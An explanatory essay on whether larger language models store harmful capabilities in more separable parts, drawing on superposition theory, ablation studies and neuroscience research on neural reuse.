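# Does scale make harmful capabilities in AI models more modular and easier to isolate?

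## What it means for a capability to be modular or easy to isolate

Modularity in a neural network is the degree to which separate parts of the network do separate jobs. A large language model may have learned how to write malicious software or grow a dangerous pathogen alongside everything else it learned. If the parts responsible for that capability are separate from the rest, a developer could remove them from the finished model, or monitor them and raise an alarm when they become active. If the same parts also support ordinary programming and biology, removing them damages those abilities too.

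It is unclear whether harmful capabilities are easier or harder to isolate in larger models. A model's scale is how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it has. Developers usually increase training data and computation along with size, so it is hard to attribute an effect to size alone.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists in turn. The parameters that control the updates, usually called weights, stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input. A prompt about cakes and a prompt about explosives run through the same weights but produce different activations.

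Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens, so the list for "it" can take up information about the noun that "it" refers to. The neurons, which belong to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), process one token's list at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a value that depends on that sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the running total of all head and neuron contributions, called the residual stream, as a shared channel that they read from and write to. The standard design doesn't assign any head or neuron to a particular subject, so any specialisation comes from training.

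The same work distinguishes components from features. A component, such as a head or a neuron, is a place where computation happens. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Features don't necessarily correspond to individual neurons, partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A circuit is a subset of the components that accounts for the network's behaviour on a given task.

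### Two predictions about size

One prediction is that capabilities become easier to separate as models grow. A small network has too few neurons to dedicate some to each task, so the same parts must handle many tasks. A larger network has enough neurons to dedicate parts to particular tasks.

The rival prediction is that larger networks share more mechanisms across tasks, so a harmful capability becomes more entangled with harmless ones as size increases. A larger network with more training data is more likely to learn the structure that tasks have in common, and can then use one mechanism where a smaller network uses several makeshift ones.

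Research on how models handle several languages offers some evidence that larger models share more across languages and some that they share less. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that larger models tend to work in a space specific to each language, while smaller ones tend to work in a common space. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the circuits that different languages use for subject-verb agreement and finds that their similarity rises with model size in some model families and flattens in others. These results may not conflict, because the first concerns features, the second concerns the answers that form in a model's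 middle layers, and the third concerns circuits. A model could share more by one of these measures and less by another.

### Specialization and reuse

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) treats modularity as two properties, specialization and reuse. A network specializes if it uses different parts for very different functions, and it reuses parts if the same part performs the same function each time that function is needed. A calculator has both properties if one unit handles every multiplication and nothing else.

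For language models, the terms need slightly broader definitions. A part is specialized if it matters for one kind of task and little for others, and reused if it contributes to several kinds. A large model can have many parts of both types, so finding that specialized parts become more common with size does not show that reuse declines.

Csordás and colleagues looked for the weights behind a function by first training a network on a whole task and freezing its weights. They then gave every weight an on-off switch and trained only the switches, on one subtask, with a penalty for each weight left on. They called the final switch settings a mask, and the weights left on are the ones needed for the subtask. Inverting the mask removes those weights and shows what the network can still do without them.

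One test trained networks to add and multiply two-digit numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The networks tended somewhat to use different weights for each operation, more so in the middle layers than in the first and last. Another test asked for two additions, a+b and c+d, through separate inputs and outputs. The networks learned two adders, although one would have been enough. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input in steps, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2% and left the second at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum cut its accuracy to 2% and left the first at 99%. Typical networks therefore specialized but did not reuse the same weights for the same operation, and what they did share depended more on the location of inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the operations.

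Duplicate copies of a skill within a network can make the skill harder to remove. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for one sum from every layer except the first and last, the network still scored about 90% on both sums. They took this to mean that the network held several subnetworks, each able to compute the sum.

Their results also bear on the argument from shortage. They trained one network on a series of image tasks, freezing the weights each task used. New tasks shared few weights with old ones until a layer filled up, then began to share more. This fits the first prediction, although the networks were tiny compared with a language model and the tasks had little structure in common.

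*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) joined two small modules into one network whose task required recognizing two handwritten digits. The modules divided the work mainly when neurons or connections were scarce. When both modules saw both digits, specialization appeared at about the size at which one module could no longer recognize both. This is compatible with the previous result, though the two seem to conflict. If a whole network is too small, its tasks have to share weights, but if a single module is too small for two tasks, the other module has to handle one of them. Separate wiring had little effect by itself, since the modules specialized strongly only when very few connections ran between them.

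### What "isolated" can mean

People may mean any of four things when they call a capability isolated. A mechanism is sparse if only a few weights or neurons are critical to it, wherever they are in the model. It is spatially local if the critical parts are close together, for example in a few neighbouring layers. A capability is separable if someone can disable it without much harm to the model's other capabilities. Information is decodable if someone can read it from the model's activations, whether or not dedicated parts produce it.

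Suppose a model can no longer write fraudulent emails once an engineer switches off 200 of its million neurons. The mechanism is sparse, but it is not local if the 200 neurons are scattered from the first layer to the last. If the model also can no longer write honest business letters, the capability is not separable.

Researchers usually decode information from a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) retrained a network's output connections to test which digits each half could recognize. Performance was excellent even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the activations still contained so much of the original image. The test measured something about the trained network only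 after they forced the signal through a bottleneck of five neurons.

Philosophers of mind draw similar distinctions, mostly in response to Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* listed nine marks of a mental module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) defines a system as functionally dissociable if damage can disable it with little or no effect on other systems, which is the same as separability. A system is strongly localized if its circuitry is limited in extent and serves that system alone. The circuitry does not have to be in one piece, so "localized" here is closer to sparse and specialized than to spatially local.

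### Ablation and the damage matrix

Separability is a claim about how damage affects a model's abilities, so testing it requires damaging the model. Researchers do this by ablation, which means disabling chosen weights or neurons and measuring which abilities suffer. The logic comes from neuropsychology. Patients with lesions in Broca's area of the brain have trouble producing speech, and patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first function and spares the second, and another injury does the opposite.

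The results for a model fit in a damage matrix, with a row for each set of disabled parts and a column for each capability. The figures below are invented.

| Parts disabled | Points lost on capability A | Points lost on capability B |
|---|---|---|
| A's parts | 30 | 2 |
| B's parts | 20 | 25 |

The top row looks modular because disabling A's parts lowers B by only 2 points. The bottom row does not, because disabling B's parts lowers A by 20 points, most of the 25 points A loses when its own parts are disabled. An obvious explanation is that A relies on B's parts and adds some of its own, as designing a poison relies on general chemistry, and that the search for "A's parts" found only the additions. A is then separable from B, but not the reverse. This helps a developer if A is the harmful capability. If B is, removing it also does serious damage to A, which an experimenter who tested only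 the top row would not have discovered.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, offer an index that scores a whole matrix. It takes the smaller of the two intended losses and subtracts the larger of the two unintended ones, with a floor at zero. With losses as fractions, the example gives

min(0.30, 0.25) − max(0.02, 0.20) = 0.05,

on a scale where 1 is a perfect double dissociation. Had the second ablation cost A only 2 points, the index would be 0.23. A single number is convenient but hides which direction failed.

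Even the lopsided matrix rules out the explanation that A and B both depend on the general health of the network and that each ablation merely lowers it. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, a work on methods in experimental psychology, contains a short proof that if two scores both rise and fall with one underlying quantity, no change in that quantity can raise one score and lower the other. Suppose the intact model scores 80 on each capability. With A's parts disabled, it scores 50 on A and 78 on B. With B's parts disabled, it scores 60 on A and 55 on B. Because the score on A is higher in the second damaged model and the score on B is lower, a single cause cannot explain both. This result still falls far short of showing that A and B are two clean modules.

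Real matrices can be just as lopsided. In the addition and multiplication test, a simple feedforward network started at 100% on both operations. When Csordás and colleagues removed the addition weights, it scored 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. When they removed the multiplication weights instead, it scored 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication, which gives an index of 0.03. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so part of the asymmetry may come simply from removing more weights. A fair test also disables an equal number of randomly chosen parts for comparison.

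Whether a capability looks modular also depends on what the experimenter disables. Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and compared two tasks with no computation in common. In one type of network, ablating neurons gave an index of 0.00, while ablating directions in the activations, each a mixture of many neurons, gave 0.47. The two tasks were therefore separable, but ablating whole neurons did not reveal it. They report a similar split between grammar and meaning in language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but there they tested which sentences lay close together in each set of directions and did not measure damage from ablation.

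*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in both directions for language models. Such results should be interpreted carefully even when the matrix is clean. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to older simulations in which distributed networks produced double dissociations without having separable components in any strong sense. A clean matrix can also come from two copies of one skill, as the two adders show.

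### Knowledge, skill and willingness

A capability is what a model can do, even if it normally refuses to do it. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still be able to, and a reworded request or a little further training may draw out the explanation. An ablation that makes a model refuse more often may therefore leave the capability intact.

Capabilities include both knowledge and skill. Knowledge consists of facts that a model can reproduce, such as which nutrients a bacterium needs. Skill is the ability to handle new cases, such as working out why a culture died. Knowledge should be easier to isolate, since a rare fact appears in few texts while troubleshooting is useful almost everywhere. The distinction matters for both main approaches to removing capabilities, because either could remove a set of facts but leave the skill of using them. Unlearning changes a finished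 model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. Gradient routing controls which parameters learn from which data during training, to concentrate a capability in chosen parts of the model.

A harmful capability is one that enables serious harm, and most are dual-use, meaning they also have legitimate uses. Finding a memory error in a program, for example, takes the same work whether the goal is to repair the program or to break into it. Because harmfulness depends on a capability's consequences, nothing in training pushes a network to store harmful capabilities separately unless the data or the developers mark the difference. Safety training does mark it by teaching models to refuse some requests and answer others, so the willingness to help could have its own parts in the network even where the underlying skill does not. A model that can plan an attack on a water supply may do so with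 the same parts it uses for chemistry, control software and general planning, in which case a search for a separate "attack" part would find nothing to remove. Detailed facts about one toxin are a more promising target for removal, because the model needs them for little else.

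## Why limited capacity makes networks share parts, and what more capacity changes

The expectation that larger models will separate their capabilities is based on an explanation of why smaller ones mix them, and superposition is central to that explanation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how superposition arises in networks small enough to inspect completely.

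### Five features in two dimensions

Their network receives n numbers, one for each feature, compresses them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to recover the originals. The features are artificial. Each is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A single matrix W does both the compression and the recovery, and its column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i:

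h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b, the bias, is a list of constants, one for each output. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. An error on a feature of importance 10 costs ten times as much as the same error on a feature of importance 1. Nobody sets these importances in a language model. There, a feature matters to the extent that it helps predict the training text, which depends partly on how often it occurs.

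Two features interfere when their directions are not perpendicular, because the reading for one picks up part of the other. In m dimensions, at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular. Without ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. Adding ReLU makes the result depend on how rare the features are.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, analyzes the case where each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and is present with probability p. If the network stores the first feature and ignores the second, its expected error is p. It can instead store both in opposite directions, so that a positive number means the first and a negative number means the second. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, so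 the expected error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower expected error whenever p is below one half. If each feature appears in 5% of inputs, the error is 0.005 with a shared dimension and 0.05 with a dedicated one.

Elhage and colleagues found that when five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, share two dimensions, their directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while non-neighbouring ones are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. The table gives the readings before the bias and ReLU, for directions of length 1 and features at full strength.

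| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, ReLU removes the two negative readings and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, and training lengthens the directions to compensate. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the same bias leaves only feature 2, which is not in the input. Errors like this raise the average loss only slightly, because two or more of the five features occur together in only about 2% of inputs.

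Elhage and colleagues then made one of the five features rarer than the others. The other four directions moved towards that feature's direction. Once the feature was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the rare feature no longer had a direction.

### How training divides up capacity

A feature can therefore have a dimension of its own, share one, or go unrepresented. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain which of these happens by treating capacity as a budget. The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension it occupies,

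Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

A feature's capacity is 1 if no other direction overlaps with its direction Wᵢ, 1/2 if it belongs to an opposite pair, and 2/5 if it is a corner of the pentagon. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss falls when the feature gets slightly more capacity. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, because otherwise moving capacity from a feature with a lower benefit to one with a higher benefit would reduce the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below this common level even when it has none, and it gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that level when it has a whole dimension.

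Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared inputs:

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · (vᵢ/λ) − 2/(k − 3), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

Here vᵢ is the feature's importance and k is the kurtosis of the features, a statistic that rises as they become rarer. The cutoff λ is set to make the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, so it falls as the network gets wider. The formula holds for k above 3. For more common features, sharing dimensions is never optimal, so each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

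The table applies the formula to five invented features with k = 11, which corresponds to features present in about one input in six.

| Dimensions | Importance 10 | Importance 6 | Importance 4 | Importance 2 | Importance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The least important feature is absent from the two narrowest networks, shares a dimension in the next, and gets its own only when every other feature has one. If a harmful capability depends on features like this one, a small model may lack it. As models grow, the capability would first appear mixed with others and become separate only later, if ever.

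A feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with a different neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the directions stay perpendicular but each neuron responds to both features. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons respond to several features even though the network has enough dimensions for all of them. Random starting weights can place two features on one neuron, and training may leave them there.

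### What changes as networks get wider

A network can use extra dimensions to separate the features it already has or to represent new ones. In Elhage and colleagues' model, when there are far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features learned, so the wider network has as many features per dimension as the narrower one.

This can't continue once the network represents every feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features, with about 50 present in each input. Narrow networks represented only some of the features, though always more than they had dimensions. Wider networks represented more, until they represented all 10,000, and the number of features per dimension peaked at around that width. Adding more width then reduced the overlap between features. The width needed to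 represent every feature grows roughly in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present at once. When some features were more frequent than others, the rare ones were the last to get directions as width grew, and the frequent ones took up more space.

Whether larger language models are becoming less crowded therefore depends on how many features they have left to learn, which nobody knows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It distinguishes weak superposition, in which a network represents only the most frequent features, from strong superposition, in which it represents all of them with overlaps. Under strong superposition, geometry largely determines the remaining error. If many directions spread out evenly in m dimensions, where m is the network's width, the typical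 squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. The error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width roughly halves it. About m²/2 directions can stay this close to perpendicular, so doubling the width quadruples their number. At a width of 4,000, there can be about 8 million such directions, with a typical overlap of 0.016.

Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the matrix that converts a model's final activations into predictions. Squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. These models have at most a few thousand dimensions for a vocabulary of more than fifty thousand tokens, so the tokens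 alone put them in superposition, even without more abstract concepts. Larger models can remain in superposition while the interference falls.

The evidence covers one matrix at the end of each model, and Shi and colleagues note that a matching exponent does not identify what causes the loss to fall throughout the network. Width also grows much more slowly than parameter count. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, so at a fixed size a wider model has fewer layers. Liu and colleagues estimate that parameters rose as the 2.5th power of width in the Chinchilla series of models. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters is about 2.5 times as wide, which cuts squared overlap by about 60%. Liu and colleagues observe that models above 70 billion parameters seem to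 have grown mainly in depth, which would reduce interference less.

Under this theory, a wider model should make features easier to isolate in some ways. Each feature should be easier to decode, since reading it picks up less of the others, and a change along its direction should disturb them less. But features may still share neurons and weights, because nothing in the geometry gives each one its own.

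### Why tasks share parts even when there is room

A shortage of neurons is only one cause of sharing. Even when neurons are not scarce, sharing a mechanism lets a network learn tasks with common structure from fewer examples. Suppose ten tasks each need a million weights to analyse the input and ten thousand to produce the answer. Ten separate networks would have to learn 1.01 million weights per task, while a network with a shared analysis stage would have to learn 110,000, about nine times fewer. *Learning Model Bias* (2019) argues formally that when the shared part is much larger than the separate parts, every example from every task helps to train the shared part, and the saving approaches a factor equal to the number of tasks.

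Ordinary training can produce the shared solution without being designed to. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed networks that connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output. Each combination of input and output could have its own pathway, or many combinations could share one. Both arrangements can bring the training error to zero, but a shared pathway learns faster because more of the training examples update it. By the time the separate pathways begin to contribute, the shared one has largely solved the task.

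The shared pathway also worked for combinations the network had never seen in training. In tests with altered images of digits and everyday objects, performance on unseen combinations became nearly perfect once training covered about 40% of the combinations. With few trained combinations, or with large starting weights, the network could do well on the combinations it had trained on but failed on the others. The networks were much simpler than a language model, since the researchers specified which pathways were active for each input and everything else was linear.

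This may explain why Csordás and colleagues' networks learned two adders when one would have been enough. Each pair of numbers in that test led to only one output, which resembles the case with few trained combinations. Language models train on text in which the same skill appears with many subjects, formats and purposes, so they should be under more pressure to share parts.

Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, also encourage networks to share features. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, show that for simple networks learning two tasks together, the penalty on a feature is proportional to √(a² + b²), where a and b are the strengths with which the two tasks use it. If both tasks use one feature at strength 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate features. Sharing lowers the penalty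 even when the network has more parameters than the tasks require. They also found that networks that learned one task first and then adapted to another tended to reuse features, although they could still learn new ones where the tasks differed. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (2021) extends the point to networks of unlimited width, which still use a common representation for all their tasks when training penalizes large weights.

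### What pulls tasks apart

Two tasks interfere with each other when they need the same parts of a network at the same time. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports experiments in which networks with shared representations learned faster but did worse at performing several tasks at once. The potential for interference grows with the number of tasks, while the benefit of sharing grows with their difficulty. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) treats the choice between shared and separate representations as an optimization problem whose solution depends on how much the environment rewards performing tasks in parallel.

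It is unclear how strongly this applies to language models. The model processes each request in a separate run, so one user's chemistry question can't interfere with another user's poem. Within a single request, though, the model has to use grammar, subject knowledge and planning together, so training favors keeping them from interfering with one another. This pressure would be weak for a capability that the training text rarely requires.

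Developers can also use training to encourage parts of a network to specialize. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a training loss that makes modules compete for inputs. The modules specialized, and the network remained as accurate as one without them. The experiments were small and gave modules to only a few layers, but they suggest that an incentive to specialize may matter as much as capacity.

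### From spare capacity to a dedicated harmful circuit

Size alone isn't enough for any step of the argument that scale makes harmful capabilities easier to isolate. In that argument, a larger model has spare capacity, some of that capacity goes to the harmful capability, the capability then gets its own circuit, and a developer can remove the circuit without much other damage.

A model has spare capacity only if it runs out of useful features to learn. Larger models are usually trained on more data, which gives them more features to learn, and the token measurements suggest that models up to 70 billion parameters were still crowded. Larger models have more selective neurons, but that alone doesn't show that they share less.

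Even when a model has spare capacity, a rare capability is likely to be among the last to receive it. Instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen appear in very little text, so the features specific to them do little to reduce the average loss. A rare feature can still get capacity earlier if it is very useful when it does occur, and developers can raise a capability's importance by training on it directly. Finding flaws in software is common in training data and commercially valuable, so it should get capacity much earlier. It also has more in common with legitimate work, so training is more likely to build it from shared parts.

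Rarity also affects which features share a direction. Shi and colleagues note that features that seldom occur together can use opposite directions with little interference. A feature specific to pathogens might therefore overlap with an unrelated feature, such as one for legal contracts, and removing its direction could damage an ability that nobody thought to test.

A feature with its own direction may still share its circuit with other features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a simple function to each of 100 inputs. When training minimized squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When training penalized large errors more heavily, it handled all of them, with each input using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 inputs. Switching off the neurons for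 one input would therefore disturb dozens of others, even though each input has its own recognizable pattern of neurons. Overlapping features can also appear connected in the weights when neither helps compute the other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these spurious connections a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example.

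The final step, removal, depends on which other skills use the circuit. The argument from capacity works best for isolated facts, which overlap with other features mainly because capacity is limited, since sharing doesn't help the model generalize. But these facts are also among the rarest things a model learns, so they are the last to get capacity of their own.

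## Reuse and specialization in brains of different sizes

Neuroscientists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether brain functions depend on specialized regions or on shared ones. Their evidence is relevant to scale because brains range from a few hundred neurons to many billions, and because nobody designed the parts of a brain for separate jobs.

### The massive redeployment hypothesis

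The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued in *The Massive Redeployment Hypothesis and the Functional Topography of the Brain* (2007) that evolution often produces new mental abilities by combining existing brain regions in new ways, while those regions keep their existing functions. He presented this as a middle position between strict localization, in which each region has one function, and holism, in which functions belong to the brain as a whole.

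Three predictions follow from the hypothesis. A typical region should take part in many kinds of task. Older regions should take part in more tasks than newer ones, because they have been available for longer. Recently evolved abilities should use more regions than older abilities do, and those regions should be more widely spread, because more useful parts already existed when these abilities appeared and those parts were unlikely to be neighbours. If evolution had instead built a dedicated circuit for each ability, the circuits should have stayed compact, since short connections use less energy.

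Anderson's *Evolution of cognitive function via redeployment of brain areas* tested the predictions on 135 published brain-imaging experiments covering attention, perception, imagery and language. Each experiment subtracted the activity in a control task, leaving only the activity specific to the ability under study. Of 124 brain regions, 86 were active in at least one task, and those 86 were active in 9.36 tasks on average. Fifty-seven regions were active in at least three of the four categories, and 15 were active in only one.

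Anderson measured how widely each task's regions were spread by counting the steps between neighbouring areas from one active area to another. The average was 4.82 steps for language, 3.71 for perception and 3.13 for attention. Language also activated more regions per task (7.81, against 4.88 for perception and 5.26 for attention). Both results fit the third prediction, since language evolved much later than perception or attention.

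*Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) later reported a larger analysis of 1,469 experiments in eleven domains, including action, vision, emotion, mathematics and reasoning. Anderson ran it once with large brain regions and once with small ones.

| Division of the cortex | Active regions | Share active in two or more domains | Average number of domains, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large regions | 66 | 98.5% | 9.09 |
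| Small regions | 968 | 91.8% | 4.32 |

The amount of reuse therefore depends heavily on the size of the regions. The small regions had only about 11 recorded activations each, so they were very unlikely to show up in all eleven domains even if they served them all. But a large region can also look reused because it contains several specialized ones. The same could be true of the small regions, which each cover about 1.5 square centimetres of cortex. That area holds roughly ten million neurons, more than many large language models have across all their layers.

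The second prediction has the weakest support. Researchers disagree about which areas are older, so Anderson assumed that areas at the back of the brain are older than areas at the front. In the first data set, the correlation between a region's position and its number of tasks was −0.41, so position accounts for about 17% of the variation. In the second, the correlation between position and number of domains was −0.31, which accounts for about 10%. Several researchers objected to Anderson's assumption in commentaries published with the article. Petrov, Jilk and O'Reilly pointed out that position correlates with many things besides age. Aisenberg and Henik argued that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, serves more functions than older areas do because it connects to so much of the brain.

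### Workings and uses

Naming a brain region after one task is misleading if the region takes part in many. Bergeron, in *Cognitive architecture and the brain*, separates high-level cognitive functions, such as recognizing faces, from the simpler operations that individual regions carry out. Anderson adopted Bergeron's terms, in which a region's "working" is the operation it performs and its "uses" are the tasks that operation contributes to.

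One of Anderson's examples is a circuit involved both in sensing one's fingers and in representing numbers. Electrically stimulating one site in this part of the brain disrupted both finger awareness and calculation, so the overlap is more than a coincidence in brain scans. Anderson and a colleague suggested that the circuit works as a register, an ordered row of slots that can each hold a value, and that both tasks could use it.

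Bergeron applies the distinction across species. Broca's area contributes to language and music in humans, while its counterpart in macaques has other uses. But both might detect rule-based patterns in sequences of events, which would help a monkey order its actions and a person follow a sentence. A brain area's working could thus stay the same for millions of years while its uses change.

If tasks share regions, the differences between them must come largely from how the regions combine. In an earlier analysis, Anderson found that domains with overlapping regions still differed in which regions were active together.

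The distinction also applies to dual-use skills, though only by analogy, since a brain region is very different from a part of a language model. A model that finds memory errors in programs might have a mechanism that tracks whether incoming data will fit in the space reserved for it. This tracking is the mechanism's working, and repairing and attacking programs are two of its uses. Anything specific to the attack would have to be in other mechanisms, such as those for writing code that exploits the error, or in how the mechanisms are connected.

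Researchers disagree about whether abilities built from shared parts can be separable at all. Anderson thinks the brain is more like a boom-box whose radio and tape player share chips than a hi-fi system with separate components. Changing a chip to improve the boom-box's radio may also change how tapes sound, whereas the owner of a hi-fi system can replace the tape deck without affecting the radio.

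Ritchie and Carruthers replied that two abilities can share parts and still be separable, because damage can be limited to the parts they don't share. Even if they share every part, they may use different connections between those parts, so cutting one set could disable one ability and spare the other. This argument doesn't show that brains are arranged this way, but it suggests that ablating whole neurons or attention heads could miss a separation that cutting specific connections would reveal.

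Other commentators doubted that a brain region's workings are fixed. Toskos Dils and Flusberg cited experiments in which researchers rewired ferrets so that the auditory cortex received input from the eyes. It developed much of the organization typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it. A region's input therefore partly determines what it computes. In favour of fixed workings, Anderson argues that if any region could easily take on any job, the brain would save wiring by using neighbouring regions for each task, and language would not be so spread out.

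In *Massive redeployment, exaptation, and the functional integration of cognitive operations* (2007), Anderson also compared redeployment to the way software engineers reuse components, but later acknowledged a limit to the comparison. A program can make a new copy of a component each time it needs one, while a brain has only one copy of a given circuit, so two tasks that need it at once can interfere. A transformer is somewhere in between, because it has one set of weights but applies them separately to every token, so it can use the same mechanism in many places in a text at once.

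### Reading and neuronal recycling

People have been writing for only a few thousand years, too short a time for evolution to have produced a circuit for reading. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain reading by neuronal recycling, in which a culturally learned skill reuses circuits that already do something similar. Unlike redeployment, which happens over evolutionary time, recycling happens within one person's life and can change the circuit it reuses.

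Their main evidence, as Anderson describes it, is that a region specialized for recognizing written words appears in the same place in readers of different languages and scripts. If learning could put this region anywhere in the brain, its location should vary more. Scripts also resemble one another. Their letters average about three strokes, and the strokes meet in particular shapes, such as a T or a Y, about equally often across scripts. This suggests that writing systems have adapted to what the visual system already does well.

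The theory predicts that skills less like what the available circuits already do are harder to learn, and that learning them is more likely to disrupt the circuits' other functions. Something similar may happen in artificial networks. When Lippl and Lindsey trained networks on one task and then adapted them to another, the networks tended to reuse features from the first. A harmful skill that a language model acquires late in training might likewise be built mostly from features the model already has.

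Recycling also shows that specialization and reuse can occur together. The word region became specialized through learning by taking over circuits that had an earlier visual function.

### The case for specialized regions

Activity in a brain region during a task doesn't prove that the task depends on that region. Klein notes that the scanner signal reflects the input a region receives more than the output it sends, so a region could look active even when its inputs cancel out or are too weak to make it respond. Some of the overlap in Anderson's data could therefore be activity that spreads to regions without helping with the task. Recently active neurons respond less when stimulated again, so Klein suggested testing whether doing one task weakens a region's response to a second. If it does, the same neurons probably contribute to both.

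The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher has made the best-known case for specialized regions. In 1997, she and her colleagues described an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responds much more to faces than to other objects. Later studies found that the area also responds to cars and birds, which Anderson cites as evidence of reuse. But a weaker response to cars doesn't show that recognizing cars depends on the area. When doctors stimulated the face area of a patient in 2012, the faces he was looking at became distorted, while other objects changed little or not at all.

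Kanwisher also objects to pooling data from different people. The position of a specialized area varies from person to person, so averaging can blur two neighbouring areas into one that seems to serve both functions. In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain* (2011), Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Kanwisher avoided this by locating the language areas in each participant separately. They then gave the same people other tasks, including arithmetic, working memory and music, and most of the language areas responded little or not at all. Fedorenko and colleagues later found that Broca's area contains a language-selective part right next to a part that responds to many demanding tasks. This could explain why pooled studies find Broca's area active in so many domains.

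Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems, so language is largely separable from these abilities. This is true even though the language network spans the frontal and temporal lobes and was the most widely spread of the domains that Anderson compared. Researchers have since looked for similar divisions inside language models.

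These findings count against the broadest reading of reuse, in which nearly every region serves nearly every domain, but they are compatible with reuse within the language network. Speaking and understanding could share most of their parts even if neither shares many with arithmetic. In *Neural Reuse and the Modularity of Mind* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli tries to reconcile the two positions. He argues that small brain regions may be modules, each with its own specialized operation, and that whole abilities such as language are combinations of modules that other abilities also use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that evolutionary psychologists had already loosened Fodor's concept of a module. With definitions this flexible, calling the brain modular does little to establish whether a particular ability is separable.

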